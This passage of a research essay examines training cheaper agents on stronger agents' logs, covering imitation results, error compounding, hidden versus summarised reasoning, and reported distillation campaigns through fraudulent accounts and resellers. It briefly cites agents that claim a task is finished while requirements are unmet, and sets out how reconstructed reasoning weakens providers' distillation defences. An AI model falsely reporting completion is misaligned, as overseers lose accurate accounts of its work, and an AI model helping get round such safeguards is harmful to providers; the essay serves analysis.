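Within a single recipe, more data generally helps. Raoof and colleagues' student improved as they added examples, although the returns diminished once they drew repeatedly on the same few sources of tasks. The groups in the table used different tasks and teachers, so the comparison isn't evidence that more data hurts, but it does show that the number of trajectories alone predicts little about performance. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026), the paper behind Terminal-Lego, reports that training on its set raised Qwen3-32B's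 score from 3.4% to 24.3%, about three points short of the result from a rival set some thirty times larger.

The student's scores depend heavily on the choice of training tasks. Raoof and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter student separately on 10,000 trajectories from each of 95 task sources. Scores on a 100-task sample of SWE-bench Verified ranged from 0% to 32%. Software issues helped most with SWE-bench, and questions from computing forums helped most with terminal tasks.

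The student's starting point matters even more. Qwen3.5-27B, a newer and slightly smaller open model, scores about 41% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 without this extra training, which is higher than every student in the table. Training on trajectories still improves it. In *Terminal-Universe*, 32,000 trajectories raised its score to 52.8%. In *FACET* (2026), only 1,200 successful trajectories raised it from 40.8% to 47.6% on version 2.1 of the benchmark. These scores are hard to compare across papers because *Terminal-Universe* implies a starting score of 46.2% on version 2.1 for the same model, while *FACET* reports 40.8%.

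*Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan, 2026) reports the highest score on terminal tasks. Training on 1,590 successful trajectories from an unnamed stronger teacher raised a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model from 60.7% to 69.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The researchers chose which of four saved versions to release by comparing them on part of that benchmark, which may have slightly inflated the result. The student could already reason and code well, and training rewarded it only for reproducing the teacher's actions. Those actions followed consistent patterns, as the teacher's first command explored the project in 99% of the trajectories and it ran a test before 79% of its submissions.

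A small team of programmers could accumulate 1,200 trajectories, the size of *FACET*'s set, since Pearce found 556 session files on a single machine. But the team's logs would be worse training data because the tasks would repeat, many sessions would end without a test that determines whether the agent succeeded, and most of the reasoning would be missing.

Old trajectories can also start to hurt training as student models improve. In *Tmax* (2026), adding other groups' data to a training mix improved Qwen3 8B but made the newer Qwen3.5 9B worse, probably because some of that data came from weak teachers. Logs from last year's best agent may therefore quickly become less useful.

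All these students work through text. Agents that operate a graphical interface also have to interpret images and click in the right place, so results from a terminal may not carry over to them.

### How small errors add up

A classic result in imitation learning limits how much damage a student can do once it drifts away from its teacher's histories. Let $\varepsilon$ be the highest probability, at any step, that the student picks a wrong action when it starts from one of the teacher's own histories. In the worst case, after one mistake it gets every later step wrong. In a run of $T$ steps, a first mistake at step $t$ then spoils the remaining $T-t$ steps. Adding this up over all the places where the first mistake could fall gives

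$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T-t) = \frac{T(T-1)}{2}\,\varepsilon .$$

*Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives this bound on the student's extra errors and credits it to a 2011 paper by Ross and co-authors. The sum leaves out the first mistake, but counting it would add at most $T\varepsilon$. Either way, the bound grows with the square of the length of the run. With an error rate of 1%, the bound is about half a wrong step in a run of 10 steps and 49.5 wrong steps in a run of 100.

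The bound is much lower if the teacher corrects the student in situations that the student itself reached. If this training brings the error rate down to $\varepsilon$ in those situations too, the expected number of mistakes is at most $T\varepsilon$, or one in a run of 100 steps. This assumption is stronger than the earlier one because a student acting alone meets a wider range of situations, many of them unusual. Lyu and colleagues therefore call their version of the result conditional and do not claim that it removes the problem.

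A cruder calculation shows what error rates mean for finished tasks. If a task takes 100 steps, every step has to be right, and the steps are independent, a student with 99% reliability per step succeeds with probability

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37 .$$

At 99.8% reliability the figure is $0.998^{100} \approx 0.82$. The second student is only slightly more reliable on each step, but it finishes more than twice as many tasks.

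Real agents usually do better than this because they can notice and repair mistakes. If the student in the leap-year example edits the wrong line, the next test run fails and it can try again. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps and repairs four out of five before they become fatal. Only 0.2% of its steps then contain a fatal error, so its chance of success is again about 82%, ignoring the extra steps that the repairs take. On a long task, learning to recover can therefore help as much as making one-fifth as many mistakes.

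The calculation can also overestimate the student's chance of success, because mistakes are not independent and a student that has made one is more likely to make another. Sandha and colleagues describe agents that repeat a step that has already failed, or say they have finished when a requirement is still unmet. In such runs, the student does not act on the available test output.

Two papers have measured this drift. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) found that the teacher assigns steadily lower probability to the student's words as a run goes on, and that longer training does not fix this. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found that the further one follows a teacher's trajectory, the less likely the student is to have taken the same path. Neither measurement gives a rate of failed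 tasks, but both show the growing mismatch that the bound assumes.

### Remedies that work from logs alone

The simplest remedy is to discard failed trajectories. Sandha and colleagues kept a coding trajectory only if all the required tests passed, and a terminal trajectory only if an automatic checker accepted the result. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) finds that successful trajectories train better terminal agents than failed ones. If an old log does not end with a convincing test, anyone training a model on it would have to rebuild the project to check whether the run succeeded, or guess.

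Other researchers keep failed runs, as in the SkillSynth set in the table above, which contains 10,680 successful and failed trajectories from the open model MiniMax M2.7. *Toward Scalable Terminal Task Synthesis via Skill Graphs* (2026), which describes the set, argues that failed runs still demonstrate how to diagnose errors and recover from them. The student trained on this set scored 29.6%, so failures don't necessarily ruin a training set, but the direct comparison is better evidence and favours filtering. Filtering by final result also keeps examples of recovery, because many successful runs include a mistake and its correction.

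Raoof and colleagues found that favouring trajectories with more turns improved their training sets, but they did not establish why. Longer trajectories may contain more recoveries from mistakes, or they may come from harder tasks.

Cleaning up the trajectories also matters. Singhal and colleagues removed runs in which the agent found the answer in the project's Git history or on the internet, got stuck rereading the same files, or wrote malformed tool calls. In an early version of their recipe, a student scored 37.8% on SWE-bench Verified with the mask that keeps tool results out of the loss, and 27.5% without the mask.

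Reinforcement learning, which needs no teacher, can follow imitation. Lyu and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student. After imitating full trajectories from a 72-billion-parameter teacher, the student averaged 43.0% on eight sets of mathematical and factual questions. Standard reinforcement learning then raised its average to 48.2%. The gain fits the view of Lambert and the Zyphra developer that copied data is mainly a starting point.

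Singhal and colleagues report, from their own training and other groups' work, that very long supervised fine-tuning can reduce what a model later gains from reinforcement learning. A laboratory with millions of trajectories might therefore do best to fine-tune on only some of them.

### Remedies that need the teacher

In Lyu and colleagues' method, SCoRe, the teacher corrects the student's own attempts. The student first learns to operate its tools through ordinary imitation on a fifth of the data, then attempts new tasks alone. If it fails, the teacher reads the whole attempt and rewrites only the step with the earliest error, and the student continues from there. In the leap-year task, the teacher might replace an edit to the wrong function and leave the remaining work to the student. If the student fails again, the teacher corrects the next error, up to five times. A solved task yields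 a trajectory written mostly by the student, with teacher corrections only where it went wrong.

Fine-tuning on these trajectories raised the average from 43.0% to 46.1% with the same number of training tasks. Lyu and colleagues then added reinforcement learning in which each attempt starts just before the student's original error. The student receives a partial reward for reproducing the teacher's correction and a smaller one for only avoiding the old mistake. This raised the average to 52.3%, slightly above the teacher's 51.1%. Starting each attempt from the beginning of the task raised it only to 48.4%, so the shorter attempts account for much of the improvement.

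Old logs cannot supply these corrections, but getting them from the teacher can take few tokens. Most tasks that needed help needed only one correction. Each correction used an average of 811 tokens for mathematics problems and 1,260 for search tasks, counting both the teacher's input and output.

Standard on-policy distillation is slow and requires a running copy of every environment. Liao and colleagues found a way to use stored trajectories instead. Their method, prefix replay, cuts off a stored teacher trajectory before some step. The student reads everything up to the cut, including the recorded tool results, and writes its own next action. The teacher scores that action token by token, and training moves the student towards the teacher's probabilities. The student's action is never run, so training involves no tool calls.

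Choosing where to cut a trajectory involves a trade-off. Late in a trajectory, the student would seldom have reached the recorded history alone, so practice there is less relevant. If the student creates the history instead, it may reach situations so unlike the teacher's own that the teacher's advice becomes unreliable. Liao and colleagues keep the teacher's history but choose early steps more often. In most of their experiments, each step is 60% as likely to be chosen as the one before, so the fifth is about 13% as likely as the first.

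One of their experiments isolates what a live teacher adds. The student was Qwen3-4B, and the teacher was the same model after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with a Python tool. A short first round of fine-tuning had already raised the student's average on six mathematics benchmarks to 45.0%. Training it further on the teacher's trajectories, as one could do with logs, raised the average only to 46.1%. Ordinary on-policy distillation reached 55.1%, and prefix replay reached 57.2%. The same stored trajectories therefore added about one point when the student imitated them, and about twelve when the teacher scored the student's own actions. On search questions, prefix replay and ordinary on-policy distillation scored about the same, at 40.5% and 40.6%.

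Prefix replay was also at least four times faster per attempt than the ordinary version. It removes the need for live tools, but someone who holds only session logs could usually rebuild those with some effort. It still requires the teacher's probabilities on text that the student has just written, which the logs do not contain.

A stronger teacher isn't always better in these experiments. With prefix replay, the 4-billion-parameter student reached 52.5% when its teacher was a 30-billion-parameter model that averaged 62.7%, but it scored higher with the teacher of its own size. Raoof and colleagues also found that the model with the best benchmark scores was not necessarily the best teacher. So withholding the strongest agent's trajectories may hinder a copier less than the difference in scores suggests.

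### New harnesses, new tools and longer tasks

Along with the skill, a student can also learn habits specific to the setting in which its training data was recorded. Singhal and colleagues tested their large model in several harnesses after the shorter round of fine-tuning. It solved 71.3% of SWE-bench Verified in OpenHands, their standard harness for SWE-bench. In five others, including Codex and Claude Code, it averaged 54.8%, with 48.4% in Codex. Some harnesses may suit the tasks less well, but a drop this large suggests that the student had partly learned to work in one particular setting.

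Varied training data seems to help. After the additional training stage, which used trajectories from more than ten harnesses, the average in those five rose to 63.3% while the OpenHands score barely changed. Singhal and colleagues did not compare this with trajectories from a single harness, so they cannot say how much the variety itself contributed. *Terminal-Universe* reports easier transfer, with its student gaining 11.9 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in one harness and 10.4 in Claude Code.

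This may be a minor obstacle for a programmer who wants a cheaper model to use in Claude Code, because all the logs from Claude Code have the same tools and format. It is a bigger obstacle for a company that sells a general-purpose model, which has to work in other harnesses too.

The evidence on new kinds of work is fairly encouraging. Raoof and colleagues set aside five benchmarks until they had finished designing their training set. Their student model's score rose from 6.8% to 47.8% on a test of medical record tasks and from 9.3% to 44.0% on financial research. On Aider Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose only from 28.9% to 32.4%. Much as in Kang and colleagues' results, the largest gains came where the untrained model could hardly get started, so they probably reflect general competence with tools more than new knowledge of medicine or finance.

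Longer tasks are a harder test because errors compound. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B on trajectories from synthetic tasks, which raised its score by 5.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2, where a run can last 100 turns. On a benchmark that allows 1,000 turns, the model gained 3.8 points and reached 21.9%. This gain is smaller in points but slightly larger relative to the model's starting score. The skill therefore carried over to longer tasks, although the model still fails nearly four in five of them.

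### Equal scores and equal agents

Several of these papers report that a student has caught up with a much larger model. For instance, *FACET*'s 27-billion-parameter student came within 1.5 points of a 397-billion-parameter model on Terminal-Bench 2.1. That is useful to anyone who needs a cheap terminal agent, but it doesn't make the two models interchangeable, because the student was trained specifically for this kind of task and the benchmark measures little else.

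Even a student that beats its teacher on average may have different strengths and weaknesses. Lyu and colleagues' final student outscored its teacher by 26.5% to 17.0% on one set of olympiad problems, but lost by 28.7% to 35.3% on a 2025 mathematics competition. It also trailed on the factual questions that require the most searching. Its advantage came largely from reinforcement learning, and the teacher had received no special training for these tasks.

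The gap between a teacher and a student that only imitates it is clearest on the hardest tests. NVIDIA's student solved nearly three quarters of SWE-bench Verified but only 11.7% of DeepSWE, or 15.7% with the additional training stage. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives its teacher, GLM-5.2, 44.0% on version 1.1 of DeepSWE. Singhal and colleagues do not state which version they used, and the harnesses may also differ, but these differences would have to be very large to account for even the smaller gap of 28 points.

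## How much is lost when the teacher's reasoning is missing?

Most students in the experiments above could learn from the teacher's reasoning, but session logs usually contain at most a summary of it. A company collecting an agent's outputs through the provider's interface can request summaries as it goes, but nobody can request them for a session that ended months ago, so the missing reasoning matters more for old logs than for other trajectories.

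### What reasoning adds to a list of actions

Actions without reasoning show what the teacher did but not why. A student that sees many edits like the leap-year fix without the reasons could learn to change the code whenever a test fails, even when the test is wrong. The Frontier Model Forum calls reasoning traces a prime target for copying because they reflect how a model reaches its output. Anthropic reported in February that Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning in a later phase of its campaign.

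On the other hand, an agent has to act to find things out, so its actions reveal much of its plan. A one-line answer to a mathematics problem can leave out pages of work, but an agent that suspects a bug opens the file, changes a line and runs the tests, and the log records each step with its result. A competent programmer could reconstruct most of the thinking behind the leap-year run from its five steps.

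Which argument is right depends on the step, and the teacher's reasoning matters most for subtle fixes. Even if the code and the failing test contain every fact needed to find such a fix, the student can learn from the teacher's reasoning how to get from those facts to the fix. A student that can already write out such reasoning itself needs the teacher's much less.

### Full reasoning against summaries

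Anthropic measured the difference on long coding tasks and published the result in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* on 12 October 2026. According to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news article by 许 about the post, a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4% of SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summarised reasoning solved 71.8%.

The 8.6-point difference amounts to 43 of the benchmark's 500 tasks (402 solved against 359), which is probably too large to be luck. If each score comes from one attempt at every task, the standard error of the difference is about 2.7 points, less than a third of the gap. This calculation ignores variation between training runs on the same data, but 8.6 points is well above the one or two points that Singhal and colleagues consider possible noise.

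It's harder to say how much of the teacher's skill the summaries failed to pass on. That depends on what the student could do before training, and 许 gives no such score and doesn't name the student. If the starting score was $b$, the summaries delivered this share of the gain that the full reasoning delivered:

$$\frac{71.8 - b}{80.4 - b}$$

The share changes a great deal with $b$:

| Hypothetical score before training (%) | Gain from full reasoning (points) | Gain from summaries (points) | Share kept with summaries |
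|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50.4 | 41.8 | 83% |
| 50 | 30.4 | 21.8 | 72% |
| 60 | 20.4 | 11.8 | 58% |
| 70 | 10.4 | 1.8 | 17% |

The two published scores are consistent with either a small or a large loss, depending on the student's score before training. If the student began at 30%, summaries worked nearly as well as the full reasoning. If it began at 70%, the summaries were almost useless, and hiding the reasoning prevented most of the possible gain.

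The account also doesn't include a student trained on actions alone, which is the condition closest to a default Claude Code log. Such a student might have scored about 72% too, if the summaries added nothing to the actions, or it might have scored much less. It could even have scored more, because training on summaries teaches the student to write short summaries before it acts, in place of whatever longer reasoning it would otherwise have written. Some of the 8.6 points may be due to the student learning to reason too briefly, a habit that training on actions alone wouldn't necessarily teach.

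Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that, on realistic tasks, a capable student learns more from full reasoning than from a summary, but it isn't evidence that a copier gains little without the reasoning. A score of 71.8% is about what NVIDIA's student reached after learning mostly from an open model, although the two students may have started at very different levels.

OpenAI published a similar comparison on 20 November in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. According to O'Shei, it trained students on coding and defensive security workflows, some with exact reasoning traces and others with high-level summaries. The students with exact traces did better. O'Shei gives no scores, so the result supports Anthropic's finding on the direction of the effect but doesn't show its size. OpenAI measured the students after supervised fine-tuning followed by a small amount of reinforcement learning,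 so the advantage of exact traces remained after the second stage.

Both companies compared exact reasoning with summaries, which was the right comparison for deciding which to show customers. But a programmer with old logs that record only actions would want to know how training on actions alone compares with either.

### What reinforcement learning does to the gap

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that most tests of this kind stop too early. Earlier studies of defences against distillation, and an evaluation in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), measured the student immediately after it had imitated the teacher. A serious competitor would then train the student further with reinforcement learning, as sceptics of distillation also stress. The student's score after that training is what matters, and a defence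 that looks strong after imitation alone may not affect it.

To show that a competitor would want both stages, they trained small models on mathematics problems by imitation, by reinforcement learning, and by one after the other. These were single-answer problems, where the student writes out a solution and a program checks the result, with no tools and no agent runs. In all cases the student saw the teacher's complete working. The scores are averages over three sets of problems:

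| Student | Before training (%) | Imitation only (%) | Reinforcement learning only (%) | Imitation, then reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 |
| Gemma2-2B | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 |

Doing both worked best every time, but the last two columns show that the teacher sometimes added little to the final score. Compared with training without a teacher, imitating first raised the Llama and Gemma students' scores by six or seven points, but the Qwen students' scores by only about one point or less. Withholding the reasoning could therefore hardly have lowered the Qwen students' final scores by more than a point.

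The main experiment used the Llama student, which stood to lose more without the teacher's reasoning. The teacher was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning. One copy of the student learned from the teacher's full reasoning, and another learned from a reconstruction of it. To make the reconstruction, a separate model first summarised each trace, keeping the steps and key results but leaving out the full derivations. A weak 3-billion-parameter model then expanded each summary into full-length reasoning. The result only had to be useful for training, even if it differed from what the teacher had written.

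Right after imitation, the student with the filled-in reasoning did worse than the other. Javaheri and colleagues found that after reinforcement learning, the two scored essentially the same on the harder problem sets, Minerva Math and MATH500, and both beat a student that had skipped imitation. On GSM8K, an easier set of school-level word problems, the student with the filled-in reasoning sometimes did worse.

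They then repeated the test with three commercial models whose providers hide the reasoning: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. This time they used the summaries that the providers return to customers, and the weak model also saw the final answers. The researchers had also obtained the hidden traces for Claude and GPT, through a weakness that they disclosed to the companies, so they could compare the two. After reinforcement learning, the students again performed about equally well. They had no full traces from Gemini to compare with.

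For the open teacher, a control experiment shows that the useful content came from the stronger model rather than the weak model that wrote the solutions, and that enough of it survived in the summaries to help the student. When the weak model wrote solutions without seeing any summaries, its student did no better on the hard problems than one trained by reinforcement learning alone.

### How far the mathematics results carry

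These experiments differ greatly from training a coding agent, in both the subject and the student models. The students had 3 billion parameters because the researchers lacked the computing power to run reinforcement learning on anything larger. Anthropic's student solved most of a benchmark of real software problems, so it was presumably a far more capable model.

The hidden reasoning was also short. Claude Sonnet 4.6's traces on the training problems had a median length of about 175 tokens, or roughly a paragraph. At the model's highest effort setting, the median was still only 430. A summary of a paragraph can keep nearly everything in it. If an agent has spent thousands of tokens on a concurrency bug, a summary could omit much more, and a weak model would have to invent much more to reconstruct the missing reasoning.

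When Javaheri and colleagues trained the open-teacher students for a second round with harder questions, the student with full traces moved slightly ahead, while the other recovered what it had lost on GSM8K. This fits the idea that exact reasoning matters more on harder problems, but one small difference in one pair of students is weak evidence.

Full reasoning doesn't always help, either. In a side experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student rose from 70.0% to 80.1% with the usual teacher, but fell to 54.4% when it learned from the reasoning of a newer model, Qwen3-14B. The test limited answers to 2,048 tokens, so the student may have scored lower because it had learned to reason at greater length than that. The result fits Lambert's remark that some good teachers unexpectedly make a student worse, and it is another reason to be careful with any single comparison between full and partial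 traces.

Javaheri and colleagues believe that their result would extend to agents. They argue that summaries also reveal a lot in agent runs, and that an agent produces many intermediate outputs while a mathematics model produces one answer. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. OpenAI's comparison is closer to the practical case, and there the exact traces kept their advantage after reinforcement learning. The two findings don't strictly contradict each other. OpenAI used only a little reinforcement learning, and O'Shei doesn't mention any attempt to expand the summaries before training on them. Either of these differences, or the difference in tasks, could explain why the gap closed in one case and persisted in the other.

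### Why rough reasoning can be enough

Reinforcement learning needs occasional successes. If a student solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k .$$

A student that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has a 0.8% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, so during reinforcement learning it will almost always get no reward and learn nothing from the problem. If imitation first raises its success rate to 5%, that chance becomes 34%, and reinforcement learning has some successes to build on. Imitation therefore only needs to make the student succeed occasionally, and a rough account of the method may do that as well as an exact one.

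Javaheri and colleagues tested models with up to 128 attempts per problem. Imitation did more than reinforcement learning to raise the chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts, while reinforcement learning did more to raise the chance of solving it on the first attempt. This difference explains why combining the two stages works better than using either alone.

They also adapt a known mathematical result that helps explain why the teacher's exact words can stop mattering. Let $r(y)$ be 1 if the student's answer $y$ is correct and 0 if not. A common form of reinforcement learning maximises the average reward plus a bonus for variety,

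$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_S}[r(y)] + \beta H(p_S),$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the student's answers, a measure of how varied they are, and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. Now define an ideal distribution that favours correct answers and treats all of them alike:

$$p^*(y) = \frac{e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

with $Z$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Writing out the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the student and this ideal gives

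$$\beta\,\text{KL}(p_S \,\|\, p^*) = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_S}[r(y)] - \beta H(p_S) + \beta \log Z .$$

The last term doesn't depend on the student, so maximising reward and variety is the same as moving the student towards $p^*$. Because $p^*$ doesn't depend on the teacher either, a student that began with the teacher's exact reasoning has the same target as one that began with a rough reconstruction. The teacher affects the result only through the student's starting point.

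In practice the starting point still matters, because training stops long before the student reaches the ideal. With a small amount of reinforcement learning, as in OpenAI's test, a better start should still improve the final score. It should also matter more on long agent tasks, where each attempt is expensive and a student with no useful plan may never succeed.

### Students trained on answers or actions alone

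Javaheri and colleagues cite earlier work that also filled in missing reasoning, using a model trained for the purpose. On mathematics, science and coding benchmarks, students that learned from this model's invented reasoning consistently did better than students that learned from the answers alone or from the answers and summaries together. The comparison with summaries bears on Anthropic's 71.8%, because it suggests that training directly on summaries understates what someone could learn from them.

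Answers to questions are still a poor substitute for actions, because a trajectory records many decisions made along the way and their results, not just what comes at the end. For agents, the better evidence is Sandha and colleagues' student model for terminal tasks, which could already reason well and gained 8.4 points from training that rewarded only the teacher's actions.

The working habits this student seems to have picked up are visible in a log without any reasoning. We can't tell from its gain how much the teacher's reasoning would have added, but the gain is good evidence that actions alone can teach something. Lambert's description of data without reasoning as "very hard to train on" may hold for a student that also has to learn to reason, but be too pessimistic for one that already can.

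### Logs with no readable reasoning

For a programmer who wants a cheaper model for everyday work, the choice of student model probably matters more than the teacher's missing reasoning. A recent open model that already reasons before it acts could learn from the logs how the stronger agent explores a project, which tests it runs and when it stops. A small model that has never learned to reason would see the same commands without learning how to choose between them, and would probably do worst on the tasks the programmer had been paying the stronger agent to do.

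Filling in the reasoning might help that small model. If the log has no summaries, the model that fills in the reasoning has less information than Javaheri and colleagues' model had, but more than in their control experiment, where it had only the question. The log still contains the commands, the test results, the final explanation and perhaps a few progress updates. The century rule, for example, is easy to explain given the leap-year fix. But the explanation may come from hindsight. A model that has been shown which file contained the bug can write a confident reason for opening that file first, when the real agent was guessing. A student trained on that reasoning would learn to express confidence that the information available to it doesn't support.

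Reinforcement learning could correct some of these bad lessons, since confident wrong guesses earn no reward. But a large laboratory can afford to rebuild more of the logged projects for reinforcement learning than a small team can. Hiding the reasoning may therefore hinder a small team with saved logs more than it hinders the well-funded competitors that providers want to stop.

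## Where large collections of trajectories come from

One programmer's session logs make a small training set. There are four ways to collect tens or hundreds of thousands of trajectories. A company can keep the logs of its own staff or customers. Researchers can gather logs that users publish or donate. Businesses that sit between users and a model, such as toolmakers and resellers of access, can save the traffic that passes through them. Finally, someone can send tasks to the teacher purely to collect its answers.

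Of these sources, only querying the teacher to collect training data produces trajectories on demand. Staff logs, published logs and intermediaries' traffic are by-products of ordinary work. They show what people ask agents to do, but nobody chose the tasks for their training value, and many have no test of success. Someone who queries the teacher for training data can choose the tasks, attach tests and request summaries of the reasoning. Most of the publicly available figures are for such queries.

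### A company's own staff and customers

The clearest public hint about staff logs is in a September 2026 joint advisory from three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies say the Chinese company MiniMax used Claude Code for its own software development. Unless MiniMax turned logging off, that work would have left session logs on its developers' machines. The agencies also accuse MiniMax of distilling skills from Claude Code and several Claude and Gemini models in late 2025 to improve its M2 model, but they don't claim that MiniMax trained M2 on its own programmers' logs.

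MiniMax also reportedly tried to make Claude Code identify itself as a MiniMax product. The company may have been preparing training data, since a student model may copy the name its teacher uses, but it could equally have wanted an in-house tool under its own brand.

The advisory's passage on MiniMax gives no number of sessions, but a company's logs could contain many. If 200 programmers each had as many session files as Pearce's 556, their company would hold about 111,000, slightly more than the 100,000 trajectories that Raoof and colleagues used. Far fewer would remain if the company kept the default deletion setting.

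In its September threat report, Anthropic describes three Chinese companies that put their own customers' requests to Claude. One of them, Moonshot, forwarded requests meant for its Kimi models and showed customers Claude's answers without telling them. In one ten-day period it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and it saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The requests came from real jobs, including that of an engineer who was building an internal system for a large state-owned enterprise and sent code and working passwords from several major companies.

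According to Anthropic, DeepSeek did much the same but singled out customers using coding harnesses such as Claude Code and OpenCode. That choice suggests it wanted agent trajectories in particular. A programmer who ran Claude Code with what they believed was a DeepSeek model could therefore have ended up with a log of Claude's actions on their own disk.

Xiaomi saved sessions that its customers had held with its own MiMo models, many of them in coding harnesses, and replayed them through Claude to generate new training data. Anthropic counted more than 400,000 requests from over 1,500 accounts in 20 days of March and April 2026. The customers supplied the tasks but did not receive Claude's answers, so the case is partly one of querying a teacher to collect its output. Most of the queries to Claude began just as a free trial of MiMo-V2-Pro was ending, so Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered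 the trial to obtain developers' sessions. The timing is also consistent with Xiaomi running an ordinary promotion and later finding a use for the records.

### Logs that users publish

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford dataset of coding-agent sessions from public GitHub projects. The snapshot through 4 September 2026 has about 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories, with 230,000 user prompts and 2.0 million tool calls. The dataset had about 6,000 sessions in April.

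That is already more trajectories than several of the training sets used for the terminal agents described earlier, and over ten times as many as *FACET*'s 1,200. The sessions are long, averaging about 110 tool calls each. Those added since April average roughly 140, compared with roughly 50 before. Agents may be working for longer without help, or the newer projects may differ from the older ones.

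The dataset is unusual because each session comes with the project's Git history, the record of every saved change, or commit. Baumann and colleagues can therefore trace, line by line, whether the agent or the human wrote the code and whether it reached a commit. They find that 59.4% of the agents' code survives into commits.

For training, this could partly replace the test results that many logs lack. Suppose the agent writes $n_t$ lines at step $t$, and $k_t$ of them reach a commit. The training program could weight that step by the share that survived:

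$$L = -\sum_{t} w_t \log p(a_t \mid h'_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{k_t}{n_t}.$$

If a programmer kept 10 of the 40 lines from one edit, that edit would count a quarter as much as one kept in full. But steps that open files or run tests write no lines, so they would need some other weight, such as the share of lines kept across the whole session. The most common specific request in the dataset, at 18.2% of annotated prompts, is for help understanding existing code, and when the user wants only that, there may be no commit to learn from.

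Survival is also an imperfect sign of quality. A programmer may throw away good code after a change of plan, or keep bad code without reading it. In 41.1% of the sessions, agents wrote at least 99% of the committed code, which is known as vibe coding. Baumann and colleagues ran a security scanner on each commit and found 0.47 new problems per 1,000 added lines in vibe-coded commits, compared with 0.12 in commits that humans wrote alone. A student trained to imitate all the surviving code would also learn from the lines with security problems.

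Users' replies provide a second label. In 45.7% of the Claude Code turns that Baumann and colleagues analysed, the user corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. Including interruptions raises the share to 50.2%. In one session, a user complained that an animation felt slow. The agent changed the delay between individual cards, the user replied that the container around them was the slow part, and the session ended without a commit.

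A user who complains about an agent's mistake identifies the turn that went wrong and often explains why, which gives more information than a failed test. A training program could show the student the mistaken turn and the complaint but compute the loss only on the repaired turn, using the same kind of mask that excludes tool results. This would help somewhat to teach recovery, although the mistakes would still be the stronger agent's, not the student's.

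Deleting every turn that drew a complaint would remove nearly half the data, and much of it might be fine. In 39.2% of analysed sessions, the user behaved like an "Expert Nitpicker", the dataset's label for someone who gives precise, targeted corrections. One such user told the agent not to put a few lines into a separate function. That is a style preference, so a student model could reasonably learn from the agent's turn before the complaint.

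Public repositories also suit reinforcement learning, because their Git history often makes it possible to restore the project to its state before the agent began. Someone would still have to recreate any databases or outside services and write a test of whether the agent succeeded. SWE-chat's published findings concern how people work with agents, so they don't show how well a student model trained on its sessions would perform. Its sessions also come from people willing to work in public, and private company code may require different habits.

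### Traffic through toolmakers and resellers

An intermediary can collect much the same record without accessing users' machines. Claude Code normally sends the conversation so far with each request, including earlier tool calls and their results. A proxy that relays the last request of a run therefore receives most of the trajectory at once, unless the user compacted the conversation during the run.

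Anthropic doesn't sell commercial access to Claude in China, which has created a market for resellers known as "transfer stations". Their operators often save exchanges without the users' knowledge, according to Anthropic, and some sell the records to AI laboratories. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought transcripts from data vendors. The transcripts came from people who had used Claude through third-party applications and routing services that logged the exchanges.

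SenseTime is the clearest public example of a laboratory that trained a model on records of other people's ordinary work with a stronger model. Anthropic doesn't say how many transcripts there were, what share came from coding agents, or which model SenseTime trained.

MiniMax went further, according to Anthropic, and set up its own reseller through a shell company. The service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax built it to collect exchanges for training. That is plausible, particularly since the shell company doesn't disclose its owner. However, the product list alone is weak evidence, because a reseller in China would have a commercial reason to offer models that customers can't buy directly.

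The only numbers for this trade are about the proxy networks, not the records they save. In February Anthropic reported that one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. No one outside these businesses can tell how many of those customers' requests they kept.

### Queries sent to collect the answers

Researchers generated most of the training sets in the experiments above by querying a teacher, and American companies do the same with Chinese models. Fortune (2026) reports that the US laboratory Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, released in July.

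The disputed cases involve closed models and false identities. In February, Anthropic disclosed more than 16 million exchanges and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, which targeted agentic coding and tool use. Anthropic caught that campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges also covered computer use and vision. DeepSeek had far fewer exchanges, which focused on reasoning and grading answers.

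Anthropic's later counts are far higher:

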